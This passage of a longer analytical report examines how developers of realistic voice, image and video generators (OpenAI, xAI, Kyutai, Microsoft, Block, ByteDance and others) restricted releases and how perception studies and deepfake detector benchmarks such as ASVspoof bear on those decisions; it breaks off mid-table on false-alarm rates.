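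Any customer of OpenAI's programming interface, by contrast, can create a new voice from a written description, without a recording or anyone's consent. OpenAI forbids customers to ask for an imitation of a named person. The company therefore restricts copying a real person's voice much more tightly than creating a new voice that sounds human. This makes some sense, because an invented voice is of little use for impersonating someone's daughter, but a fraudster could still use one to pose as a bank employee whom the victim has never met.

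xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, went from speech generation to voice cloning within weeks. Basenor's *Grok TTS* dates the first speech service for developers to 16 March 2026 and custom voices to 30 April. In xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement, the company presents lifelike copies as a selling point and relies on two checks. The customer reads a phrase aloud, which software compares with the expected words, and then software confirms that the same person made the longer recording. xAI promises, "You can't clone a voice from a pre-existing recording".

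That promise is hard to reconcile with xAI's developer documentation, where xAI tells enterprise customers to create a voice by uploading an audio file and lists no field for a spoken phrase. xAI may verify consent in some other way for these customers, such as through their contracts, but the documentation doesn't describe one.

Access to xAI's service is otherwise broader than access to OpenAI's. Ordinary customers can make up to 30 voices for free without talking to a salesperson. The main limit is that xAI offers custom voices only in the United States, excluding Illinois, and Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows the same restriction in June. xAI doesn't explain the exclusion. A plausible reason is Illinois's unusually strict law on biometric data, which covers voiceprints, and if so, that law has limited this model more than any finding about how it sounds.

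A developer's consent checks protect people only from that developer's own customers. When OpenAI announced its cautious approach in March 2024, somebody had already used ElevenLabs' technology to fake President Biden's voice in phone calls. OpenAI's decision therefore could not have made such calls impossible, but it could still have made them rarer, or prevented a large increase if its version had been cheaper or better known.

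### Releasing the voice but not the copying

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't check consent each time someone uses them to clone a voice. To try to solve this, Kyutai, a research lab in Paris, withheld the component of its text-to-speech system that turns a ten-second recording into a numerical description of the speaker. In July 2025 it published the component that reads text aloud in the voice described, together with ready-made descriptions of hundreds of voices.

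In May, Kyutai (2025) promised to give people access to the cloning model "in a controlled way". At the July release, it said, "To prevent abuse, we do not release the voice cloning capabilities directly." On its project page, Kyutai said it wanted to make sure that people's voices "are only cloned consensually". Users who wanted more voices could donate their own.

The arrangement suits open models better than watermarking does. On its model card, Kyutai argues that users of an open model can easily switch off a watermark, and reports that in early experiments the watermarks used by existing speech systems did not survive simple audio processing. Users can't as easily restore a component that the developer never published. Most legitimate users lose little, since someone who wants an app to read the news aloud doesn't need a particular person's voice. About 151,000 people or programs downloaded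 the model in one month.

But by one measure, Kyutai was withholding a capability that others already offered. It used software to score how closely cloned voices matched the originals. In English, its model scored 77.1%, compared with 70.3% for Chatterbox and 82.5% for CSM, both of which people could download in July 2025. The scores don't measure whether listeners would be fooled, and Kyutai didn't cite them as a reason for caution.

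Kyutai did not keep to the restriction for its later work either. It also published a smaller English model that allows some cloning, with a similarity score of about 74%. In January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, people who run the model on their own machine can clone a voice "from any audio sample". Instead of withholding the component, Kyutai requires users to log in and accept conditions that ban cloning without explicit and lawful consent, according to its *Pocket TTS* card.

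Kyutai made a big change in six months, from making the abuse difficult to forbidding it. The lab doesn't explain the change on its pages for the new model. It may have seen little point in withholding what competitors gave away, or users may have kept asking for it. Either way, the earlier restriction is now much less useful, because anyone who wants to copy a voice can use the newer model.

### VibeVoice, closed after it opened

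Microsoft's VibeVoice, published on 25 August 2025, is the only model here that was restricted because of reported misuse rather than feared misuse. According to the *VibeVoice Technical Report*, it can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation with up to four speakers.

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Unveils VibeVoice for Longer Conversational AI Audio* reports that every audio file was supposed to include a spoken notice that AI had generated it and a hidden watermark. The terms prohibited impersonation, disinformation and live voice conversion during calls. Microsoft still withdrew the text-to-speech code 11 days later. It hasn't said publicly what misuse it found or how much, so outsiders can't judge whether realism was the problem.

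The withdrawal was also incomplete. The vibevoice-community group keeps a copy online, and Microsoft's own project page still links to the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter speech model, although it lists the quick demo as disabled. Removing the code mainly made the model less convenient to use.

Microsoft responded more usefully with its next model, VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller system that speaks as text arrives. When Microsoft published it in December 2025, it left out the component that users would need to create new voices, which it said was to reduce misuse. It later added voices of its own, covering nine more languages and 11 styles of English. Kyutai had taken roughly the same approach in July 2025, but a month after Microsoft's release, Kyutai released a model without the restriction.

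### Dessa returns

Block's Dessa model is named after the startup that cloned Rogan's voice, and some of the same people built it. Thurairatnam leads the team, whose researchers include Hashiam Kadhim and Rayhane Mama, two of the three engineers behind the Rogan voice. Unlike the Rogan clone, the new model converses in a voice and personality of its own, and Block doesn't advertise an ability to copy a chosen person. If the model deceives people, it will mostly be about whether they are talking to a human.

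Block co-founder Jack Dorsey announced the model on 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Block Limits Dessa Early Access to AI Safety Researchers* (2026), and the project page gives no date for a public release. Block says it invited safety researchers to "find the risks we haven't anticipated" in a model that learned to talk from sound alone. *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the testers will concentrate on how such a voice could deceive people. Block's page doesn't mention deception. When Block discusses safety, it mostly argues for building the model, on the grounds that an AI that can't hear pain in someone's voice is dangerous.

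Block says that talking with Dessa "feels like talking with a person" and limits access to the model, but it doesn't connect the two, so there isn't enough evidence to say that it withheld Dessa for sounding human. A company might also withhold a research model because the model is unfinished or because the company wants to sell it. Block's payments business, Square, already uses voice AI to take orders, so a cheap model that runs on a laptop would have obvious commercial value.

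The evidence about realism is weaker than it was in 2019, when the Rogan quiz let people test whether they could be fooled. The page has six recordings, in which Dessa laughs, completes a half-remembered film title and sounds tearful about an anniversary surprise. Block describes them as live and unsteered, but it chose which ones to publish, and visitors know beforehand that one of the speakers is a machine.

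It is unclear how Dessa would do in a proper test. The spoken-dialogue study described earlier found that no system passed, partly because judges noticed odd replies as well as odd voices. Dessa is good at timing, laughter and interruption, and weaknesses in these areas probably gave many of those systems away. But Dessa learned only from recorded conversations, so a single difficult question might expose it. The safety researchers could find out fairly cheaply by having people talk to Dessa and to human strangers without knowing which was which.

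Withholding Dessa would also matter less if similar systems were already in use. IT之家 notes that OpenAI's GPT-Live, released earlier in 2026, can listen and talk at once, as Dessa can, and one of Block's recordings is a conversation between the two models. The questions relevant to Block's decision are whether Dessa is much more convincing than GPT-Live and whether it would be released as a download that nobody can monitor.

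### How much did the listening evidence matter?

No developer in these six cases gave a listening test result as its reason for holding a model back. Dessa in 2019 and OpenAI in 2024 relied largely on their own impression that the voices were realistic. Kyutai worried about what the cloning component could do, and Microsoft withdrew the VibeVoice code because of how people had used it. For VALL-E 2 and Block's Dessa, the developers presented claims of realism alongside limits on access without stating a connection between them.

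Listeners rated Microsoft's VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice favourably, but Microsoft kept VALL-E 2 closed and gave VibeVoice away. The ratings weren't equivalent, since VALL-E 2 was compared with real recordings and VibeVoice with other systems, and different teams may have had different plans. Still, it is hard to see how a rule about listener scores would explain both decisions.

These are also only the cases developers chose to publicise. A company that quietly shelves a voice model after a worrying test leaves no public record, so formal tests may affect companies' release decisions more than the announcements suggest. Other well-known models that stayed closed, such as Meta's Voicebox and Google's AudioLM, were announced with results for software that detects synthetic speech, which raise separate questions.

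A developer's impression that a voice sounds human can be a reasonable basis for caution. People could hear that Dessa's clone sounded like Joe Rogan without a 20-listener study, and waiting for a study could have meant releasing the model before testing it. But outsiders can't check an impression, and relying on one doesn't commit the developer to any result that would change its mind. Calling a voice too realistic to release is also good publicity. Dessa's model received several admiring articles, although at least two reporters could mostly tell the clone from the real Rogan.

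Developers that later widened access relied on new safeguards, not on evidence that the voices were less convincing than they had feared. OpenAI added consent checks and vetted its customers, while Kyutai, which had left out a component, switched to terms of use. Those measures mostly address impersonation, which a same-speaker test would measure better than a real-or-fake one. Of the six models, only VALL-E 2 had published listener ratings of its similarity to a particular speaker. On VCTK, real recordings scored higher than the model at every sample length.

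## Have realistic image and video models been held back on the same grounds?

*AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (Nightingale and Farid, 2022), the best-known perception study of generated faces, ended with advice about releasing models. Nightingale and Farid used 400 faces from StyleGAN2, Nvidia's image generator, and 400 photographs of real people matched for age, race, gender and general appearance. They ran three experiments, each with new participants who saw 128 of the faces.

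In the first experiment, 315 people judged whether each face was real and were right 48.2% of the time. They made about 40,000 judgments, so average accuracy was almost certainly within five points of chance, and the faces met the standard for indistinguishability applied earlier to voice clones. In the second, 219 people first learned about common flaws in generated faces and were told after each answer whether it was right, but their accuracy was still only 59%.

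In the third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. According to Scientific American, the generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Smiling doesn't explain the gap, because fewer of the generated faces were smiling (58.8%, against 65.5%). Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces* suggests that generated faces look more like an average face, which people tend to trust. The difference is small, though, and the ratings don't show whether people would act on that trust, for example by sending a stranger money.

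Nightingale and Farid asked developers to consider whether a new model's benefits outweigh its risks, and asked anyone deploying one to consider safeguards such as watermarks, which make generated pictures easier to identify. They wanted researchers to agree on guidelines for developing and sharing these models, and large technology companies to look harder at how people misuse their services. They also encouraged "reconsideration of the often-laissez-faire approach" to publishing code that anyone can build into an application.

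They did not propose an accuracy score at which a developer should withhold a model. Their argument about code depends mainly on how many people can get the technology, which they considered the most significant threat. They also worried that people could dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Withholding one model would do little to prevent this while other convincing generators were available.

The advice came too late for StyleGAN2. Before the 2020 American election, a 17-year-old invented a candidate for Congress, using a generated portrait of a middle-aged man from a public website, and Twitter verified the candidate's account.

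### Imagen and DALL-E 2

In May 2022, Google announced that it would not release Imagen, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Google had already tested how real the images looked. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) took 200 captioned photographs from a standard collection and had Imagen generate an image from each caption. Raters compared each photograph with the generated image and chose the one that "looks more real". They chose Imagen's image 39.5% of the time, or 43.9% when the researchers excluded captions that mentioned people.

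This is close to a two-alternative forced choice in which raters picked the photograph 60.5% of the time overall, and 56.1% of the time for pictures without people. Under the formulas given earlier, viewers with the sensitivity implied by the 56.1% result would get about 54% right if they judged one picture at a time. The pictures without people would therefore fall outside a five-point margin from chance in the forced choice, but just within it when judged one at a time. Raters also saw the pictures at only 256 by 256 pixels, which probably hid some flaws.

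Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. Saharia and colleagues mentioned harassment and misinformation, but wrote more about the training data and the biases Imagen had learned from it. An audit of one of the data sources had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the team's own small-scale checks, Imagen tended to produce people with lighter skin and to show people in different jobs according to Western gender stereotypes.

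"Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding" cites raters' choices as a reason to withhold Imagen, but its reasoning is the opposite of OpenAI's about GPT-2 in August 2019. Imagen did better with raters when the images contained no people, so the paper concludes that the model is bad at depicting people and lists this among the limitations that guided the decision to withhold it. Under a release trigger based on indistinguishability, the same result would have counted in favour of release.

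OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for DALL-E 2, an image model it first offered to a limited number of trusted users in 2022. They could use the model, but OpenAI held back realistic faces. The evidence it published at that stage was about how people behaved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant but who is responsible anyway* reports that OpenAI's system flagged 0.05% of the first three million images as possible violations of its rules, and that human reviewers confirmed 30% of those, or about 450 images. That number is reassuring, but it includes only violations the system caught among users OpenAI had chosen.

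In June 2022, OpenAI told testers they could now share realistic faces of people who don't exist. In the email, which Vice obtained, OpenAI credited two new safety measures meant to "minimize the risk of DALL·E being used to create deceptive content". OpenAI also said it could now block attempts to generate public figures, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*.

OpenAI did not cite a viewer test for either the original rule or the change. Unconvincing faces were evidently not why it relaxed the rule, since one tester, Patrick Clair, immediately described the model as "actually excellent at faces". Four months earlier, Nightingale and Farid had shown that people couldn't tell generated faces of nonexistent people from real faces. OpenAI now allowed that category of generated faces. Nightingale and Farid had tested a different generator, but a developer deciding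 mainly on realism would at least have hesitated. OpenAI was apparently more concerned about protecting real people from impersonation, as it later was with custom voices, but that focus left room for fake profiles like the one the 17-year-old made.

### VASA-1

Microsoft's VASA-1, from April 2024, turns one photograph of a face and one recording of speech into a video of that face saying those words. It can produce 40 frames a second with almost no delay, fast enough for a live video call. *VASA-1* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports only software tests of the model. The table shows its scores on a set of one-minute clips, mostly from lessons and coaching sessions.

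| Measure | VASA-1 | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| Match between lips and speech (higher is better) | 7.96 | 7.19 |
| Match between head movement and speech (higher is better) | 0.465 | 0.559 |
| Amount of head movement | 0.316 | 0.405 |
| Overall distance from real video (lower is better) | 105.9 | 29.2 |

VASA-1 scored higher than real video at matching lips to speech, but this doesn't mean viewers would find it more convincing. Xu and colleagues attribute the high score to a setting that strengthens the audio's influence on the video, and they found that turning it up too far exaggerates the mouth movements. VASA-1 scored worse than real video on the other three measures. Overall, it did much better than the older systems in the comparison, the best of which had a distance of about 210.

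Microsoft withheld VASA-1 although it said the model's videos still contained "identifiable artifacts" and were less authentic than real video. The researchers also trained a detector that told the videos from real ones with 97.8% accuracy. Journalists' impressions varied. Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool, declines to release it* described many of the clips as so realistic that most casual viewers would never question them. ETCentric's *Microsoft’s VASA-1 Can Generate Talking Faces in Real Time* cites VentureBeat's complaint that the movement in some of them wasn't smooth. Microsoft didn't report testing whether people could tell the videos from real ones, though a study with a few dozen viewers could have settled the question.

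Microsoft's stated worry was impersonation. Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI creates super realistic talking head deepfakes* quotes the company as having no plans for a demo, product or further technical details "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with regulations. This condition concerns users and the law, so no perception study could satisfy it. It is also hard to meet, because a developer can rarely be certain how people will use a model.

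Microsoft may still have been right to worry about VASA-1, even if viewers could often recognise its videos as fake. Someone on a video call with an apparent colleague isn't looking for flaws, and the model needs only one photograph, so almost anybody could be a target. But Nvidia, Runway and Pika already had tools for animating faces to match speech, so the added risk depended on how much better VASA-1 was. SiliconANGLE thought it looked much more realistic than the tools from Nvidia and Runway.

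### Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

By late 2025, companies were releasing lifelike video models with restrictions on their use. OpenAI launched Sora 2 by invitation in September 2025. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing a photorealistic person, and set stricter moderation rules for content involving minors. OpenAI called this a gradual approach to emerging risks and said it would refine the approach as it learned how people used the model.

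ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, added its main restrictions to Seedance 2.0 after people started using it. In February 2026 Pan Tianhong, the founder of the media outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of his face and got back a video with a voice almost identical to his, although he had not supplied a recording. ByteDance then suspended the feature, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026). Pan posts videos online, so the model may have learned his voice from them during training. If so, a photo of an unknown person might not have produced the right voice.

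One day after the model went viral, ByteDance also stopped users from uploading photos of real people. Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026) notes that the company had not explained the ban and interprets it as an attempt to preempt trouble. Sixth Tone later cited a staff member at Jimeng, ByteDance's image and video generation platform, who spoke in general terms about keeping the creative environment healthy.

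The film studios Disney and Paramount Skydance then sent legal letters over clips featuring characters such as Spider-Man and Darth Vader. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reports that ByteDance responded by promising to block famous characters and celebrity deepfakes. In March it suspended the model's global release. Caixin Global's *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026) reports that the dispute by then involved studios, unions and regulators, with an investigation in Japan.

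The suspension did not last, and ByteDance later added Seedance 2.0 to its video editor CapCut. The CapCut version blocks input images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters and puts an invisible watermark on the output. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* lists the block as a feature of that version, but also notes that developers can reach the model through ByteDance's cloud services and other companies. The protection may therefore be weaker outside CapCut. Blocking uploaded faces also doesn't stop someone from asking for a celebrity by name; preventing that requires a separate filter.

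ByteDance didn't publicly justify any of these steps with a measurement of whether viewers could tell generated video from real footage. The closest thing to perceptual evidence was one man recognising his own voice. That was enough to show the feature could copy somebody without permission, and a larger study would only have delayed the fix.

### Why a realism score can't pick the use to restrict

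Google and Microsoft withheld whole models, while OpenAI and ByteDance mostly restricted particular uses, especially those involving real people's faces. The shift from withholding models to restricting uses has not been steady, since OpenAI was limiting faces in DALL-E 2 two years before Microsoft withheld VASA-1. The developers' aims may explain the difference better than the dates. Imagen and VASA-1 were research projects, so their developers could publish papers without releasing the models. OpenAI and ByteDance wanted people to use their models, so they needed rules that left most uses available.

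Such rules work only while the company hosts the model, so they don't address Nightingale and Farid's concern about openly published code. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights still mostly has to choose between releasing the model and withholding it, unless it can leave out a component, as Kyutai did with voice cloning.

A general test of realism does little to help choose which uses to restrict, because how convincing a picture is doesn't determine whether it copies a person or character. StyleGAN2's faces fooled almost everybody but didn't depict real people. Disney objected to Spider-Man appearing in generated clips, even though nobody who sees them thinks the events really happened. As noted earlier, fabricated sexual images don't need to fool anyone to cause harm.

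Breaking the score down by subject helps a little, but it can mislead developers about what to restrict. A developer that restricted whatever looked most real would have blocked Imagen's pictures without people before its pictures of people, even though harassment and impersonation require the latter. An overall average is even less informative. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a study in which about 50,000 participants correctly identified 76% of generated photographs and 74% of real ones, in a mixture of portraits, full-figure shots and group scenes. Those figures suggest that viewers are often fooled, but they don't show which pictures could hurt someone.

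Viewers also can't tell from a video's realism whether it was made with permission. In China, people now license their faces for AI-generated dramas and advertisements. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) describes how they upload photographs, prove their identity and sign an agreement on how the likeness may appear, sometimes for about 100 yuan ($15) per short video. A viewer might find a licensed video and an unauthorised deepfake of the same person equally lifelike.

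The complaints of 2026 have mostly been about permission too. Ray (2026) reported in *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections* that the talent agency CAA called on Meta in July to protect people's likenesses better in its Muse image generator. On 30 November, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other British actors demanded urgent action against deepfakes, according to The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026).

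Perception studies can still inform rules about likeness if they test likeness directly. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used faces that viewers already knew, and its result suggests that knowing what someone looks like offers little protection against being fooled. This is much better evidence for restricting pictures of real people than a test on invented faces. It would have given OpenAI a reason to block public figures in DALL-E 2, but would not have helped it decide whether to allow invented faces.

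## Can automatic detectors make up for what people miss?

Software can pick up traces of synthesis that people don't notice, such as tiny regularities in a sound wave or a slight overuse of common words. A developer whose model fools people can therefore argue that detectors will catch what people miss. *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics* (2021) argues that automatic countermeasures can still be effective against fake voices that human listeners may fail to recognise. Later tests support this for some models but not for others, and the result seems to depend largely on how closely a new model resembles those the detectors were trained on.

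### How a detection challenge works

Much of the evidence on speech detectors comes from ASVspoof, a series of public competitions that speech researchers have run since 2015. The name refers to "spoofing", or tricking, automatic speaker verification (ASV), which some banks use to recognise customers by voice. The organisers give each team labelled real and generated clips to train a detector. The team then scores a set of unlabelled clips by how likely each is to be real, and the organisers measure how well the scores separate real speech from fake.

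*ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition with a training set of fakes from six generators and a test set of fakes from 13, 11 of which the teams had never seen. The organisers kept the details secret until the competition ended, because a bank doesn't know in advance what software a fraudster will use.

A detector gives each clip a score and labels clips below a chosen threshold as fake. Raising the threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more real speech. The usual measure of a detector's performance is its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where it misses fakes as often as it rejects real clips. A detector with an equal error rate of 5% misses one fake in 20 and rejects one real clip in 20, while random guessing has an equal error rate of 50%.

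In 2019, the organisers' own two detectors did much worse on unfamiliar generators. Their equal error rates were 0.4% and 2.7% on other clips from the six training generators, but 9.6% and 8.1% on the test set. The test-set rates also varied widely by generator. One detector had a rate below 0.2% on six of the 13 generators and 26% on another.

The organisers also tested people on the 2019 data. They asked 1,145 online participants to imagine working in a bank's call centre and to rate, from 1 to 10, how sure they were that a clip came from a human. Wang and colleagues call the best generator, A10, perceptually indistinguishable from real speech. Its ratings differed from those of real speech (p = 0.012), but the difference must be small, because it was barely detectable with about 27,000 ratings of real clips and 1,200 of A10's. If the ratings were independent, a random real clip would outscore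 a random A10 clip about 52% of the time, which is within five points of chance. The two detectors had equal error rates of 15% and 19% on A10, so in this case software made up for much of what people missed.

Listeners easily recognised the output of another generator, A13, but the detectors had error rates of 26% and 10% on it. Both people and detectors easily recognised the output of A11, which differed from A10 only in the last stage, where the software produces the sound wave.

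The 2024 competition, ASVspoof 5, was still the latest in the series in June 2026, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). It was a much harder test. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) explain in *ASVspoof 5* that the real speech came from audiobook readers recording on many kinds of equipment rather than in a studio. Contributors tuned their fakes against trial detectors, and some fakes also had filters designed to confuse detection software. All 16 types of fake in the test were new to the teams.

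Two detector designs that had done well in earlier years had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best team that used only the official training data reached 8.6%, and the best team that could also use outside data and pretrained speech models reached 2.6%.

Even 2.6% is optimistic in one respect, because the organisers find the equal-error threshold once they know the answers, while a bank has to choose its threshold beforehand. The organisers also judged the entries at a fixed threshold, assuming that 5% of clips are fake and that missing a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a real clip. At that threshold, the entry with the 2.6% rate accepted every fake, because its scores were on a different scale from the one the threshold was meant for. The rules did not require a particular scale. A team can correct this with labelled examples, but only if the examples resemble the clips the detector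 will be used on.

Later results on the same data are similar. The detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an equal error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, ranging from 0.5% to 7.7% depending on the type of fake. On another dataset, SpoofCeleb, its equal error rate was 0.03%. A developer who quoted only the SpoofCeleb figure would make detection look like a solved problem.

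The fakes in ASVspoof 5 date from 2024 or earlier. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining them, on English and Spanish clips from ten mostly newer systems, including VibeVoice and Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and the other seven ranged from 39% to 58%. A rate above 50% means a detector tended to score the fakes as more human than the real speech.

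Ordinary processing also affected detection. Converting the fakes to MP3 raised the best detector's rate from 27% to 48%. Adding white noise lowered it to about 17%, but the dataset includes noisy versions of only the synthetic clips, so this improvement may reflect the detector reacting to the noise. Organisers of newer competitions have begun to test this kind of weakness more carefully. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (2026), for instance, applied transformations that the teams had not seen to both real and fake clips.

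Most of the detectors Sharma and Wang tested had been trained on older fakes, and retraining them on recent ones would presumably help, so the results don't show that the newer systems are undetectable. But most people who rely on a detector will be using one trained before the latest generator came out.

### A detector as the answer to a listening test

Google's *AudioLM* (2022) is the clearest example of a developer responding to an indistinguishability finding with a detector. Given three seconds of recorded speech, AudioLM continues it in the same voice. Ten raters heard ten-second clips, knowing that the first three seconds were real, and judged whether the rest was real or synthetic. They were right in 51.2% of 1,000 ratings. The 90% confidence interval is about 49% to 54%, within five points of chance, although the raters' repeated answers are not fully independent.

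Google then trained a simple classifier to tell AudioLM's speech from real speech, and it was right 98.6% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of each. The paper presents the classifier as a way to reduce the risks of such realistic speech.

AudioLM's output passes through compression software that leaves its own traces, and when Google compared it with uncompressed recordings, the classifier quickly reached 100% accuracy. Google therefore compressed the real clips too, so the 98.6% accuracy reflects something other than compression. But Google trained the classifier on AudioLM's output and reports no test on clips altered to avoid detection. The result shows that a purpose-built detector can find traces in AudioLM's speech, but it is much weaker evidence that a detector already in use at a bank would have detected it.

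Meta's *Voicebox* (2023) shows why the choice of real clips matters. A classifier could trivially separate original recordings from the model's speech, but the task became much harder when Meta resynthesised the recordings, which gives real speech some of the same traces as generated speech. The classifier had apparently relied largely on those traces. They are an unreliable basis for protection because a forger might change the software that produces the final sound, and honest people may use similar software to clean up their recordings.

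Nvidia arranged a more demanding test for StyleGAN3, the successor to the image generator that Nightingale and Farid studied. According to Luebke's *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation*, Nvidia gave outside researchers StyleGAN3 images and 27,000 unpublished photographs before it released the code. One detector reached up to 95% accuracy without having been trained on any StyleGAN3 images. Another, from the Politecnico di Milano, scored 0.999 for area under the curve, which means it would rate a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random photograph 99.9% of the time.

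This is better evidence than a classifier trained on the new model's own output, because a website would be in a similar position the day after the release. But it is still a company's account of its best results, and researchers already knew StyleGAN3's family of generators well. Luebke also doesn't mention any result that would have made Nvidia delay the release. The main benefit was probably that researchers could prepare before anyone could use the code. OpenAI's GPT-2 samples gave them a similar head start with text, whereas Dessa's 2019 speech detector came out about four months after its Rogan clone.

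### Why text that fools people can be easier to detect

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its user decides how to choose among them. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) compared three ways of choosing with the 774M version of GPT-2. They trained a detector for each method and also tested university students who had first worked through ten examples. The passages were 192 tokens long, which is somewhat fewer than 192 words.

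| How GPT-2 chose each word | Students correct | Detector correct |
|---|---|---|
| From the 40 most likely words | 64% | 88% |
| From the most likely words, up to 96% of the total probability | 77% | 81% |
| From all words, according to their probability | 71% | 79% |

Restricting GPT-2 to the 40 most likely choices for each next word produced the text that was hardest for people to recognize as machine-generated and easiest for software. The restriction makes text more convincing because unlikely words often lead to contradictions and nonsense, which readers notice. But it also makes the model use common words too often. A detector trained on hundreds of thousands of passages detects this pattern, which a person doesn't notice in a single passage.

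The result for people is less certain than the result for software, because the students made only about 80 judgments of each method's output. Two of the three detectors also did badly on text from methods they had not trained on. The one trained on text from the 40-word method was right just 44% of the time on text from the unrestricted method, which is worse than guessing. The one trained on text from the 96% method was right at least 78% of the time on text from all three methods. Anyone running GPT-2 could switch methods in seconds, so a high score on text from one method doesn't show that a detector would catch someone who wants to avoid it.

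GPT-2's scores are out of date, but the explanation for them is still useful. People are good at noticing when something doesn't make sense, while software is good at detecting unusual statistics. A developer who improves a model by removing the errors that people notice may leave the statistical traces in place or add to them, though a better model could also remove both.

### Qwen3-TTS, which escaped both listeners and a detector

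Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, tested whether an existing detector would catch the voice clones that people missed. They made the clones with four open speech models. One of these, Qwen3-TTS, can clone a voice from either a recording with its transcript or a numerical summary of the speaker's voice, and they tested both. The original speech came from meetings, acted emotional dialogue, audiobooks and air traffic control radio.

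For the listening test, three people heard pairs of clips from the meetings, with 100 pairs for each system. In each pair, a real speaker and a clone said the same words, and the listener had to pick the real one. The researchers then ran clips from all four collections through an unmodified copy of AASIST, a published detector trained on the ASVspoof 2019 data.

| Speech | Listeners picked the clone as real, meetings | Detector flagged, meetings | Acted dialogue | Audiobooks | Air traffic radio |
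|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS, voice summary | 35.6% | 1% | 8% | 6% | 87% |
| Qwen3-TTS, recording and transcript | 27.0% | 13% | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| Chatterbox | 9.0% | 24% | 12% | 16% | 95% |
| XTTS-v2 | 6.0% | 89% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
| F5-TTS | 1.0% | 36% | 11% | 20% | 75% |
| Real recordings | – | 14–19% | 14% | 19% | 99% |

Listeners were right about 64% to 73% of the time with Qwen3-TTS, so its clones were distinguishable from real speech in this test, but they fooled people far more often than the other models' clones did.

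The detector was almost no help with Qwen3-TTS clones. In seven of the eight comparisons, it flagged real recordings at least as often as clones. The exception was audiobook clones made from a recording and transcript, of which it flagged 39%, against 19% of the real clips. For clones of people in meetings made from a voice summary, it flagged one in 100, against 17 of the 100 real clips.

XTTS-v2 had the opposite result. It fooled listeners only 6% of the time, and the detector caught between 86% and 91% of its clones. The 91% was for air traffic radio and is meaningless, because the detector also flagged 99% of the real transmissions. Noisy radio probably sounds very different from the studio speech it trained on. An earlier version, XTTS, was also the easiest fake in ASVspoof 5 for the detector that averaged 3.6%. Models in this family evidently leave traces that quite different detectors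 can find.

The listening results are only a rough guide. Three listeners from one workplace can't represent the public, and with 100 pairs each percentage for Qwen3-TTS could easily be off by nine points. All three said they had told the clips apart partly by background sounds, such as other people talking, which were present only in the real clips. A fraudster could add background noise, so the test may underestimate how often Qwen3-TTS would fool people on the phone.

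The detector results may understate what newer detectors can do, because AASIST learned from fakes made in 2019 and the researchers tested it at only one threshold. A newer detector would probably do better, but perhaps not by enough. Sharma and Wang's best detector was trained on ASVspoof 5 data and still had an error rate of 29% across a set of systems that included Qwen3-TTS and Chatterbox. Another detector trained on ASVspoof 5 data did no better than chance.

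Baroudi and colleagues also gave the pairs to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose AI model from Google, and asked it which clip was synthetic. On the meetings, it was wrong about Qwen3-TTS only 11% to 12% of the time, much less often than the listeners, and it was right about most of the pairs that had fooled them. However, the real clip always came first in these trials. When the researchers reversed the order, Gemini changed its answer on up to 43% of pairs for one system. If it tended to call the second clip synthetic, the published figures overstate its accuracy. Gemini also had a real clip for comparison, which a detector wouldn't have on a phone call.

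Across these studies, every combination of human and machine performance has occurred.

| | People mostly noticed | People were often fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Detector mostly caught it | XTTS-v2 | AudioLM, GPT-2 limited to 40 words |
| Detector often missed it | F5-TTS | Qwen3-TTS |

A developer therefore has to test both human listeners and detectors on the same model, because it can't infer how well one will do from the other's results.

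### What happens when fakes are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few of the clips it checks are fake. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls, of which 1 in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and its detector misclassifies 5% of clones and 5% of real callers. It catches 95 of the 100 clones, but it also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 real callers. Of the 5,090 alarms the bank gets, fewer than 2% are for cloned voices.

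The same detector looks far better when fakes are common, as they are in competitions.

| Share of calls with a cloned voice | Clones caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
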